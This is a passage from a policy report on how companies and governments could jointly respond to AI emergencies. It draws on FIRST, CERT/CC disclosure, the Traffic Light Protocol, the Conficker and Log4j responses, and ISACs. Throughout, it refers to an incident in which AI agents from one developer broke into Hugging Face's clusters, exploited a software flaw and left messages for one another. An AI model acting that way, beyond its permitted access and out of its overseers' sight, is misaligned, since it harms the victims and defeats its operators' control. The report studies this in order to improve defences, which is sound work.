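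An earlier case shows how badly a company can misunderstand a breach of its own systems. In May 2023, Chinese state-backed hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud and read US government emails. That September, Microsoft published a mistaken explanation of how they had got in. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and company experts, reported that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had let the hackers succeed. Ordering Microsoft to explain the breach in September would presumably have produced the same mistaken answer, so outside experts had to examine the evidence.

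The same board also shows why voluntary cooperation is not enough. When it investigated Chinese intrusions into telephone companies, the companies became reluctant to share information, and it could not compel them to. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose a similar board for AI incidents that could compel evidence, along with legal protection for companies that cooperate. Membership seems to work best while everyone wants the damage to stop, with compulsion becoming more important once investigators try to establish who was at fault.

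Governments have the least power to compel companies outside their borders, and most countries have no frontier developer within theirs. If agents running on an American company's model were attacking hospitals in Brazil, the Brazilian government could not quickly force the company to act, and would probably have to ask Washington to do it. If the company belonged to an operational network, Brazil's responders could contact it directly. This is a stronger reason for membership than the speed of the agents, because better domestic laws would not solve the problem.

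Open-weight models weaken both sides of the argument, because their developers can't switch off copies that others have downloaded, whether the developers are members or under orders. An attacker could run such a model on private machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 to defend itself. A hosting platform can remove the model from its site, which slows new downloads but leaves existing copies in use. Responders then have to find the machines and persuade or force whoever runs them to act. The developer is still worth consulting about how the model behaves, but it no longer has the control that made it indispensable.

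The owner of a private data centre can shut it down but may refuse to do so. A company that joins an emergency response network can leave or stop answering, so its membership does not guarantee that it will cooperate. To force a shutdown, a government needs a legal order and people who can enforce it if the data centre is in its own country, or the help of the local government if it is abroad.

### Which functions need membership?

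Frontier developers and the largest cloud providers need to be members because some of the work begins before anyone knows the right question to ask. This work includes matching indicators from different victims, working out what an agent is doing, and deciding which technical measure would stop the agent with the least damage. The companies also have to rehearse this work with the other responders, so that a cloud provider knows what evidence will justify suspending a customer at night. A smaller company hit by an incident could join until the incident ends.

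When the task is already clear, a legal duty to obey is enough. The law can require companies to preserve logs, identify a customer, suspend a named account or withdraw a model when an authorised official orders it. It can also require automatic shutdowns in advance. Companies can do these things without being partners in the response, but they need someone on duty who can check that the order is real and carry it out.

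Some decisions should stay with governments even when companies are members. A developer should be free to stop its own model in an emergency without waiting for permission. But if stopping it would disable hospitals, or if keeping it running would protect the developer's income while others bear the risk, the company should supply the facts and leave the decision to officials. The same applies to publicly blaming another state for an attack.

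A duty to answer investigators' requests is usually enough for chip firms. They can look up a buyer or check a chip's location when asked, and join the technical work if their own hardware is at fault.

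## How do computer emergency response teams and the FIRST network work?

Companies and governments have worked together on computer security incidents for more than thirty years through an international network, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It was formed after an emergency in which nobody coordinated the response.

### From the Morris worm to FIRST

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) began to spread across the internet from a machine at MIT. Within 24 hours it had hit about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online, according to *The Morris Worm*, an account written thirty years later. Experts at different sites fought it separately and, according to FIRST's own history, duplicated one another's work and produced conflicting solutions.

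The following month, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced a Computer Emergency Response Team, with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that became known as CERT/CC. DARPA (1988) argued that no organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone, because there were too many kinds of computer and network. The centre would instead build a list of contacts and connect them quickly in an emergency. DARPA wanted the list to include technical experts, site managers, officials, investigators, people in industry and executives who could make decisions.

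William Scherlis, who helped set up the centre, told Communications of the ACM that it had to be a place where institutions could safely share what they did not want to publish. Its founders expected it to be one of many such teams. The US Department of Energy started its own team in February 1989 to respond to incidents across the department 24 hours a day, according to LLNL, the Californian weapons laboratory that hosted it.

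The new teams had different funders and duties, and they struggled to work together across languages and time zones. A second worm, WANK, exposed the problem in October 1989, and the teams founded FIRST in 1990.

FIRST's *Operational Framework* (1992) lists 11 initial members, including CERT/CC, several US military teams, three teams from NASA and one from France. None was a company, although the framework allowed private members. By March 1993, the US standards institute, NIST, was announcing a coalition of government and private organisations in *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993). An AI network would almost certainly need more than government teams from the start.

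FIRST had 385 members in 82 countries in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Nonprofit FIRST aims at global coverage for cyber incident responders* (2017). It counted 834 teams in 113 countries in its annual report for 2025 (FIRST, 2025), and by October 2026 it was advertising more than 900.

### Teams and their constituencies

A response team helps a defined group of users, which FIRST calls its constituency, prevent and handle security incidents. The constituency might be the staff of one company, the universities on a shared network or a whole country. Many technology companies also have a product security team, which deals with flaws in what the company sells.

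Because member teams serve constituencies, a network can serve far more organisations than it admits. A hospital in Brazil does not have to join FIRST, because it can call a Brazilian team that serves it, and that team can look up its counterpart at a foreign company. An AI network organised this way would need to admit only teams that victims already know how to reach, rather than every possible victim.

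FIRST's admission rules require each team to supply a regular telephone number, an emergency number, an email address and a postal address, to name two representatives, and to check these details every year (FIRST, 2023). FIRST has also published contact lists, and its 2009 list includes an air force, the American Red Cross, AT&T and Apple.

These rules do not guarantee a fast answer. FIRST assesses candidates with a standard questionnaire called SIM3, under which a human should respond to another team within two working days. FIRST does not require this for entry or set a minimum standard for reaching a team in an emergency, and a team can qualify with three part-time members. Many teams presumably respond much faster, but two working days would be far too slow against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. An AI network would need to require an answer within minutes or hours, and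 test whether its members can respond that quickly.

### Encryption and admission

Teams can protect their messages with public-key encryption. Each team publishes a public key and keeps a private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the team can read it, using the private key. The team can also sign its own messages with the private key, and recipients can check the signature with the public key.

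An impostor could still publish a key under a team's name. FIRST's older *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process* addressed this by having existing members sign a new team's keys to vouch for them. A company that received a signed warning about its agents could then be fairly sure who sent it. The 2023 rules make keys optional, so an AI network would have to require signed keys to get this protection.

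A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender is competent or discreet. Slayton and Clarke (2020), in *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of the field up to 2005, describe a tight-knit community that struggled to keep up with attacks but could not easily trust newcomers. FIRST's answer is to have existing members vouch for new ones:

1. The candidate finds two member teams to sponsor it. The main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation.
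2. The candidate rates itself on SIM3's 44 items and must reach a set level on 11 of them. These include a mandate from management, a way to reach senior managers and a process for handling confidential reports.
3. The main sponsor visits, in person or by video, to check the answers and discuss trust.
4. Both sponsors write letters of support, and FIRST's staff and membership committee review the application.
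5. All members have a chance to object, and then the board votes.

FIRST estimates that this takes about seven months, so a developer could not use the process to join in the middle of an emergency.

One of the 11 compulsory items is the team's authority, or what it can do to carry out its role. A developer's security team could satisfy this by showing that it can disconnect the company's computers, even if it has no power over the company's research. That lack of power would matter in an AI emergency. Sponsors for an AI network should therefore ask whether the person who answers the phone can pause an experiment or cut off a model, and have the candidate demonstrate it.

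### The Traffic Light Protocol

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that show how far recipients may pass information on. A British government centre for protecting infrastructure created it in 1999, and FIRST took over standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The current version, from 2022, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The table uses the definitions in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

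| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it, such as those present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and among its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as security professionals, but not through public channels |
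| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. If Hugging Face had sent OpenAI the network name of the suspicious server under TLP:RED, the person who received it could not have asked a colleague what the server was for. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would have allowed that question while keeping the name inside OpenAI. A cloud provider that needs to warn its customers would want to receive the information under TLP:AMBER.

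Companies have to take more care when they share information with national teams. The Traffic Light Protocol defines a national team's "clients" to include its stakeholders and constituents, so the team could legitimately pass a report marked TLP:AMBER to many organisations in the country. The labels also do not affect freedom-of-information laws.

Compliance depends mainly on trust. FIRST strongly recommends the protocol to its members but does not require them to use it. Its 1992 framework did require members to respect any limits the sender set, and not to pass on information that came without instructions. Two members could propose expelling a team that broke the rules or failed to cooperate. The accused team could reply, and expulsion required a two-thirds vote of the steering committee.

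### Shared severity scores

FIRST also maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if, for example, an attacker can use it over the internet without a password or can use it to take full control of the machine. The score helps teams that have never worked together agree on which flaws are most urgent.

FIRST's Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws rather than incidents. A severe flaw may do no harm if nobody exploits it, and an AI agent can do great harm with a stolen password. FIRST's admission rules set no minimum standard for how a team classifies incidents. Members of an AI network would need to agree on a scale for incidents, such as the five grades that Gomez and colleagues use to decide when countries should coordinate.

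### Peers without a commander

FIRST's members include government agencies, such as the US cyber defence agency CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and companies, such as Google, Airbus, Samsung and the South African group Standard Bank, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Academic teams also belong. TENET's *South African NREN CSIRT attains FIRST membership* describes one that serves South Africa's research and education network and draws its staff from two organisations.

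The 1992 framework gave each member's representative one vote, whether the member was an army or a laboratory. Members still use their votes against the leadership. In June 2026, a proposal to shrink the board and lengthen board members' terms failed to win the required two-thirds majority (FIRST, 2026).

FIRST states that it "exercises no authority" over how its member teams organise themselves or operate. It can help a team in Kenya find the right person at Google, but it can't order Google to suspend an account. Participants remain employees of their own organisations, and the 1992 framework made each team responsible to its own constituents first.

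This lack of authority probably helps FIRST keep such different members together. Thomas Schreck of Siemens, its chairman in 2017, said that trust was difficult because many teams belong to governments that are adversaries. A government would be unlikely to let its team join a body that could give it orders or that a rival might come to control. Even so, FIRST has had to suspend some teams because of sanctions.

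In 2008, companies also founded their own consortium, ICASI, for security problems that affect several companies' products. It became part of FIRST in May 2021, and its work continues there in a group for product security teams, according to FIRST's *Press Releases*. AI developers could likewise begin with a small industry group that later joins a wider network.

In 2025 FIRST added an associate membership for organisations that share its aims but do not respond to incidents themselves. An AI network could offer a similar membership to outside researchers, such as the Nightingale Collective, which found traces of OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

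### A software flaw from discovery to publication

Response teams also deal with flaws that nobody has yet used in an attack. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of privately telling a product's maker about a flaw so that the maker can prepare a fix before the public finds out.

Imagine that a researcher finds a flaw in software that data centres use to keep their customers' work separate. Several vendors sell products containing the same code. CERT/CC advises the researcher to try the vendors directly, but can act as coordinator if the researcher asks for help. The case would then go through these stages:

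1. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy, as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains.
2. It tells the affected vendors as soon as practical. It includes the researcher's name unless the researcher objects.
3. It may also tell others in confidence if they can help, such as outside experts, vendors whose products are not affected and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.
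4. An embargo follows, during which everyone keeps the flaw secret while the vendors write and test a patch.
5. CERT/CC publishes a description of the flaw and credits the researcher. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally withholds a reported flaw from the public for 45 days, then publishes it whether or not a patch exists. The 45 days start with the initial report according to the policy, but with CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the vendor according to its guidance for vendors, though the difference should usually be small. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

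CERT/CC announced its 45-day disclosure deadline in October 2000, and it drew criticism at once. In a Government Technology report, Alan Paller of SANS objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but conceded that CERT/CC could not satisfy both sides. CERT/CC argues that a shorter deadline would not make large vendors any faster, and that without a deadline, frustrated researchers would publish flaws themselves to force vendors to act.

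OpenAI used the simplest form of disclosure in July, when it told JFrog directly about the flaw that its own agents had been exploiting. If CERT/CC had handled the case and known about the agents, it would probably have shortened the embargo.

### How much of this would work for AI?

Named contacts, sponsors, handling labels and equal membership are as useful against an AI agent as against a human intruder, but they are not sufficient. FIRST had existed for 36 years when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, and the two companies still needed a week to connect their findings. A contact list helps only if the victim sends the right evidence and the recipient can interpret it.

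Disclosure transfers less well to AI, because there is no exact equivalent of a patch for a model's behaviour. A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, rewrite them and test the result. A model's behaviour comes from billions of trained numbers, and the fault does not lie in any single one. The developer can retrain the model or filter its outputs, but may not be able to show that this has eliminated the behaviour rather than made it rarer.

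One advantage of hosted models is that a developer can change a model on its own servers for every user at once, whereas software vendors have to wait for customers to install a patch, and many never do. An imperfect fix that reaches every user within an hour may prevent more harm than a perfect one that half of them never install.

The 45-day deadline is harder to defend for AI. Publishing a software flaw helps the people who run the software, because they can install the patch or disconnect the machine. Publishing a method for getting a model to help design a biological weapon would give the public no way to protect itself. If the developer had no reliable fix, publication would mainly help people who wanted the weapon. A coordinator for AI flaws could still set a deadline to keep pressure on the developer, but when it expired, the coordinator might send the details to a government and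 publish only a general warning.

Another difficulty is that the source of the harm may be a member of the network. FIRST already has a version of this problem, since its members include vendors of faulty software, who would often prefer to avoid publicity. But those vendors are not usually the ones breaking into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was in effect the intruder in July. If a developer in that position sent the network an account of what its agents had done and marked it TLP:RED, the recipients could not warn the next victim without the developer's permission. An AI network should let members override a label when someone outside the network needs the information to stop serious harm.

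CERT/CC lets vendors negotiate the publication date but makes the final decision itself. It also publishes a vendor's statement even if the vendor disagrees with its assessment. As a further safeguard, a coordinator that does not build AI models could do the same when a developer and a victim give different accounts of an incident. Expelling the developer during an emergency would be a poor remedy because the other members would lose their contact at the company whose help they most needed.

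Open-weight models present the hardest problem because nobody can recall a downloaded model, and someone using one to attack others has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Downloaded software can't be recalled either, but the people running a flawed program are usually its potential victims, so they have a reason to install the patch. For an open-weight model, responders would have to protect the likely targets and trace the machines running it, which existing response teams already know how to do.

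## Have private networks handled international emergencies before?

Companies and volunteers have led the response to at least two international computer security emergencies. In 2009, they formed the Conficker Working Group to cut a computer worm off from its author. In December 2021, with more help from governments, they repaired Log4j, free software used in thousands of other products. In both cases, they moved quickly once the right people were in touch, but millions of machines stayed infected or exposed long afterwards.

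### How the Conficker group blocked a worm

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited. Many people had not installed the patch, and within months the worm had infected at least five million computers. At first it did little except wait for instructions. Its author could have used the infected machines as a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to send spam or attack important systems.

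Earlier botnets received instructions through a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker used a formula to generate a new list of 250 names every day. Defenders had to block all 250, because its author could run the same formula, register any one of the day's names and leave new code there for the infected machines to collect.

Researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate the lists in advance and register the names first. They pointed the names at their own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded every infected machine that made contact. They could not use the sinkholes to disable the worm, because it accepted only code signed with its author's private key.

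At first, a small company called Support Intelligence registered the names at its own expense, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). Piscitello worked on security at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Other companies soon contributed money, but the defenders knew that a similar effort had failed in late 2008, when the security company FireEye used the same method against another botnet, Srizbi. FireEye could not afford to continue after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.

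The defenders set up a shared mailing list on 28 January 2009. A week later, many of them agreed on a plan at a conference on domain name security in Atlanta. ICANN waived its registration fees, which it had never been asked to do before, and the companies that ran .com and four other large domains began blocking names themselves. China's registry also agreed to help, soon after a public holiday there. By the time the group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

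The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day, 200 times as many as before, and spread them across about 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .fr) instead of eight. SecurityWeek counted 103 national domains among them, and most of the registries that ran these had no formal relationship with ICANN.

ICANN had never tried to coordinate all the national registries in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong, or led to people who had no authority to act. Some registries refused to block names without a court order, and even a day's delay mattered because the list changed daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. But most cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked all the names.

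The larger list had one advantage for the defenders, because each machine running the new version would try only 500 of the day's 50,000 names. If the machines picked names at random, a single missed name would have reached only about 1% of them that day. With the older versions, it could have reached almost every infected machine online.

### What the Conficker group achieved

The fullest account of the working group's efforts is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It draws on interviews with 15 working group members, who also reviewed the draft. Nearly all said the working group had achieved its main aim of preventing Conficker's author from controlling the botnet.

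This verdict is somewhat generous. Nearly a million machines switched to the new version, partly because the group missed two or three domain names in March (the report gives both figures). The new version could also pass code directly between infected machines, without using domain names. In April, the malware's author used this ability to install spam software and a fake antivirus program. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake program, for $50 to $100 each. That figure probably includes many buyers the sellers reached in other ways, since only about a million machines were running the new version.

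The group was more successful with the older versions, which ran on far more machines and depended on domain names to receive instructions. By the time of the Rendon Group's report, the author did not appear to have sent these machines any further instructions. It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the group, since the author does not seem to have tried very hard, perhaps because of the publicity.

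Members were much harsher about the clean-up, which some called an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of the older versions. Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million computers remained infected after six years. They compared 62 countries and found no visible benefit from national centres that helped people remove such infections.

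The group could block a domain name by persuading one registry, but removing the worm required millions of computer owners to act, and many did not know their machines were infected. Rodney Joffe, who came to lead the group, also complained that defenders could not disable malicious software because the law barred them from running programs on other people's computers. People responding to a rogue AI agent could face the same problem. The developer could cut the agent off from its model, but the owners of the affected systems would still have to find and remove whatever it had left there.

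An FBI agent attended the Atlanta meeting, and the US government funded some of the most important analysis of the worm. But the government's response team, US-CERT, did not join the mailing list until mid-March. One member described the government's part in the group as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", which is an exaggeration. Members also complained that officials took information without giving any back, and that members' research appeared word for word in classified briefings without credit.

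They disagreed about whether the government should have done more. Several thought that American leadership would have politicised international cooperation, which is plausible given how much the group needed China's registry. But everyone who discussed law enforcement wanted more of it. The group could not arrest anyone itself. In 2011, the FBI and foreign police caught several people linked to the fake antivirus scheme.

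### The Log4j flaw

Log4j records what happens inside a program, such as failed attempts to log in. Its flaw let an attacker take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text that made it fetch and run code from the attacker's server. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a security expert could have spotted the danger when the feature responsible was added in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j did not have the resources for a security review.

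On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. Apache decided that an embargo was impractical because so many people used the software, and its volunteers prepared the fix on a public website. On 9 December, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, perhaps after studying the unfinished fix. Apache released the fix the next day, earlier than planned.

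The Board found no evidence that criminals or governments had used the flaw before 9 December. Five days after it became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

CISA issued a warning on the day of the fix. It had recently set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to work with technology and security companies, and it now opened chat channels where members could exchange findings. Members gave CISA 17 analyses of the threat days before publishing them. CISA also published a list of affected products, with help from independent researchers and the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre. On 17 December, it ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks.

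Such orders do not bind most private companies, but the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps. Anecdotal reports suggest the warning prompted many companies to act.

Organisations soon had more advice than they could use. Researchers kept finding related flaws, and Apache released three more updates by 28 December, so teams that had just installed one had to start again. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j, and Apache had no list of users to contact.

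When the Board published its review in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw, and attackers had exploited it less than many experts had feared. The rapid response may well have helped, but victims did not generally have to report attacks and nobody kept a central record, so the amount of damage is uncertain. The response also took a lot of time. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for "a decade or longer".

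### How the two responses compare

| | Conficker | Log4j |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Almost ten weeks from the worm's appearance to a shared mailing list, then two weeks to get ahead of it | 16 days from the private report to a fix, which came a day after the flaw became public |
| Who could act without permission | Most registries could block names, but some needed a court order | Apache could release a fix, but each organisation had to install it |
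| Who paid | Members and their employers, with help from waived fees | Volunteers gave their time, and organisations paid for their own repairs |
| Who was missing | Many internet providers, and US-CERT until mid-March | Organisations that did not know they used Log4j |
| How it ended | No agreed end, and some registries stopped blocking names | Still unfinished when the Board reported |

These two cases can't show how often such efforts fail. They are well known partly because many organisations took part and someone paid for a detailed review afterwards. The defence against Srizbi, which collapsed within weeks, attracted much less attention, and there may be many similar failures that nobody has studied.

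The Conficker group formed quickly after January 2009 because its members already trusted one another. One member estimated that 80–90% of them had worked together on similar efforts. Relying on existing contacts also meant that they overlooked useful people, such as a researcher who joined more than a month late and told the Rendon Group that "nobody invited us". As the mailing list grew, some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. In mid-March, the group split into smaller teams, with about a dozen people making the main decisions. By the end of the month, at least 300 people were on the main list.

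Neither response had a good way to finish. Conficker's defenders were discussing when to stop by February 2009 but never agreed. Most national registries promised to continue until the end of the year, and some later refused to keep blocking names for the new version. The group's mailing lists were much quieter by May, although members kept blocking names. Many had been working nights and weekends on top of their normal jobs, and exhaustion was a common complaint. One member thought Zeus, another piece of criminal software, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker. The Cyber Safety Review Board likewise found that the rush to fix Log4j had burned out security staff and delayed work on other flaws.

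Public accountability was weakest in the Conficker case. No regulator oversaw the group as it took down websites it considered suspicious. It occasionally shut down legitimate sites by mistake, though it seems to have restored them promptly. Piscitello notes that nobody formally recorded who had done what, which made the response difficult to review.

The Log4j response received an official public review within seven months. The Cyber Safety Review Board called this first investigation "a successful proof of concept" in its *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), although it was judging its own work. The Board spoke to or received information from dozens of organisations but could not compel anyone to answer. It listed Apple, VMware and Palo Alto Networks among those that declined or did not respond, even though a Palo Alto Networks executive sat on the Board. The Chinese government sent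 a statement but would not say whether it had punished Alibaba, as news reports claimed, for being slow to tell Chinese officials about the flaw.

### Temporary groups or a standing network?

None of the Conficker Working Group members whom the Rendon Group interviewed wanted a permanent organisation to manage every threat. They preferred to form a new group each time, since every threat needs different people, but they wanted shared communication tools and vetted contacts ready beforehand. They also wanted a few paid staff to keep track of daily tasks, and nobody suggested more than five.

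ICANN proposed a permanent response team for the domain name system. Disspain, who ran Australia's registry, suspected that ICANN had published Piscitello's report mainly to justify this plan. Yet Piscitello concluded only that formal arrangements should support voluntary groups without replacing them. ICANN also created a standard procedure for registries to request exemptions from their contracts, which would save time in another emergency.

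Relationships formed during an emergency can also outlast it. Microsoft described the fight against Conficker as a partial win for the attackers, but credited the group that fought it with laying the foundation for Microsoft's later operations against three other botnets.

By 2021, several permanent arrangements were in place. Alibaba's engineer could write to an established security address at Apache, and CISA could contact companies through its new group. These arrangements probably saved time, but the two emergencies were too different for a comparison of their speed to prove it.

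A standing network is likely to matter more in an AI emergency because there may be less time to organise. Conficker's defenders could take more than two months to organise because the worm was mostly inactive until it received commands. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took control of several clusters within hours. A temporary group could still handle most of the work after such an attack, but its first members would need to know beforehand whom to call.

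## What do industry information-sharing centers do, and is there one for AI?

An information-sharing center collects threat reports from organizations in one industry, checks them and sends warnings to the others. In the United States these centers are called ISACs (information sharing and analysis centers), and the banking, hospital and electricity industries each have one. The US government has planned an AI-ISAC since July 2025, but the center does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. A separate government group called Gold Eagle started work in July 2026, but it handles software flaws and does not respond to incidents.

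### Centers that belong to their members

The model dates from May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, an order on protecting essential services from attack. Private companies ran most of the banks, power grids and telephone networks that the order covered, and they had reason to hesitate before sharing their weaknesses with a government that also regulated them. The directive encouraged the companies to create a center that would gather reports, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and government, and it left the design largely to them. It described a single center, but industries formed separate ones, beginning with the financial center, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

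Most centers are non-profits that their members own and govern. FS-ISAC charges dues that rise with the size of the institution. Others have relied on public money, notably the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. Organising by industry makes sense because a warning from one member is often useful to the others. Banks, for example, compete for customers but run similar software and attract the same criminals.

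### How an alert travels through FS-ISAC

Suppose criminals send a bank in Ohio a fake invoice that contains new malicious software. The bank's security team removes the software and records the sender's address, the file's signature and the server the software tried to contact. The bank submits these indicators to FS-ISAC, either under its own name or anonymously. If it chooses to stay anonymous, the alert also has to leave out anything that would identify the bank, such as an employee's name.

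The center's analysts compare the report with others, judge how serious the threat is and add advice. They label the alert under the Traffic Light Protocol and send it to members, with the indicators in a format that security software can read directly. A bank in Texas can then block the address within minutes and search its old logs for the server. If it finds a match, it has discovered its own intrusion, which it can also report. FS-ISAC cannot require the bank to take any of these steps.

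Anonymity encourages companies to report, but it would complicate the response to an AI emergency. If Hugging Face had sent its indicators to a center like this on 13 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server in the alert without learning whose systems its agents had entered. The center could keep the sender's identity confidential and still solve this by putting the two companies in touch, if the sender agreed.

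Anonymity would also be much weaker among AI developers. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so an alert about "a bank" reveals little about which bank was affected. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so their security teams could probably guess which one had lost control of an agent.

### How well do the centers work?

There are few public measurements of how much ISACs help. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own center, says in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that ISACs have "proven" their worth. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them effective in finance, energy and healthcare. Neither supports the claim with figures. The benefit is hard to measure because an attack that an alert prevents leaves little trace. Comparing members with non-members would not show how much ISACs help either, because companies that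 join probably already have better security teams. A center could learn more by recording how many members found an intrusion because of an alert, and how long after the first report they found it.

Free-riding is a well-known weakness of these centers. Reporting an attack takes staff time and risks embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to other companies, so many members prefer to receive alerts without contributing any. Gekker and colleagues suggest membership fees, an expectation that members will contribute, and rules that make access depend on reporting. Such rules could backfire if companies sent trivial reports just to comply.

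Members already receive many alerts of little value. Attackers can change their internet addresses in minutes, so a list of addresses may be useless by the time it arrives. Someone also has to check whether blocking the addresses would cut off a legitimate service, and a small hospital may not have anyone to do this.

Centers that depend on public money can lose it. The federal government stopped funding the Multi-State ISAC in autumn 2025, and the center began charging for membership. A year later, its parent organisation partnered with OpenAI on a pilot. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. Many have fewer than five security staff, so they may well benefit. In the pilot, OpenAI supplies tools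 to these governments, which is a different role from warning them when its own agents misbehave.

### What happened to the planned AI center?

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security to work with the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set up an AI information-sharing center (AI-ISAC). The center would share information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

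In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the center's progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue". Government agencies were circulating a draft memo with several options, and he knew of no timetable. The main open question was how to divide leadership between government and industry, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen did not want to duplicate what companies already had, but he worried that a badly designed center would lead them to create "a separate, parallel group".

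The AI-ISAC apparently still has not launched. In July 2026, the newest item on CyberScoop's AI-ISAC page was still its report of Andersen's February remarks, and Gekker and colleagues were proposing that such a center be built. On 12 November, a US task force on AI was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A working AI-ISAC would have been an obvious place to send such reports.

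Companies can voluntarily share information through an older group, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which exchanged findings about Log4j. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and flaws through the group. The playbook explains what CISA will do with the information and covers cooperation with international partners, but it does not create a separate body for AI developers.

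### A new center or the existing ones?

The IT-ISAC responded to the Action Plan by arguing that the government does not need a new center. It reasoned that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that other tools, such as phishing, don't have their own ISAC. The existing centers already discuss AI threats and exchange warnings through a national council. Each also knows its own industry, so it can explain what a threat means for a water company or a bank. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks through these channels.

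The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because a new center could compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is still persuasive for familiar attacks that criminals use AI to speed up. For example, a bank that receives a fake invoice needs the same indicators whether a person or a model wrote it.

Gekker and colleagues start from a different set of problems, including stolen models, poisoned training data and AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the paper's priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper gives several reasons for wanting a dedicated body, such as an AI-ISAC:

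- A few competing developers hold most of the important knowledge, and they have few established rules for sharing it with one another or with the companies that use their models.
- Existing channels were not built to remove a developer's secrets from a report and then circulate the rest to its rivals.
- Models change so quickly that a finding may be out of date within months.
- Few analysts understand both machine learning and computer security, so spreading them across many centers would waste their expertise.

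Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. This is a minor reason to doubt what the paper says about information-sharing centers, because Irregular would gain more from the paper's proposals on testing and auditing.

The choice depends mainly on whether AI is the attacker's tool or the source of the incident. A control incident raises questions that a banking center cannot answer, such as whether an agent's odd behaviour matches a known model or whether another developer has seen its agents leave messages for one another. Specialists who had seen similar behaviour elsewhere might have taken such messages more seriously than OpenAI's staff did.

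The existing centers would still be better at reaching potential victims. A new center would take years to recruit thousands of hospitals, which would then receive two sets of alerts. It would be more efficient for a small AI center to collect findings from developers, cloud providers and model-hosting platforms and send warnings through the industry centers. The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange among some developers, but Gekker and colleagues consider its membership and depth on security insufficient.

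An AI center could do more than share information. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called for an "AI threat fusion center", a term Americans usually use for an office where several agencies combine intelligence. Gekker and colleagues suggest that similar work could happen inside an ISAC, along with joint plans for responding to incidents that affect several organisations. Such a center would begin to resemble an operational network. It would also become a tempting target, because its files would describe weaknesses that developers had not yet fixed.

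### Gold Eagle

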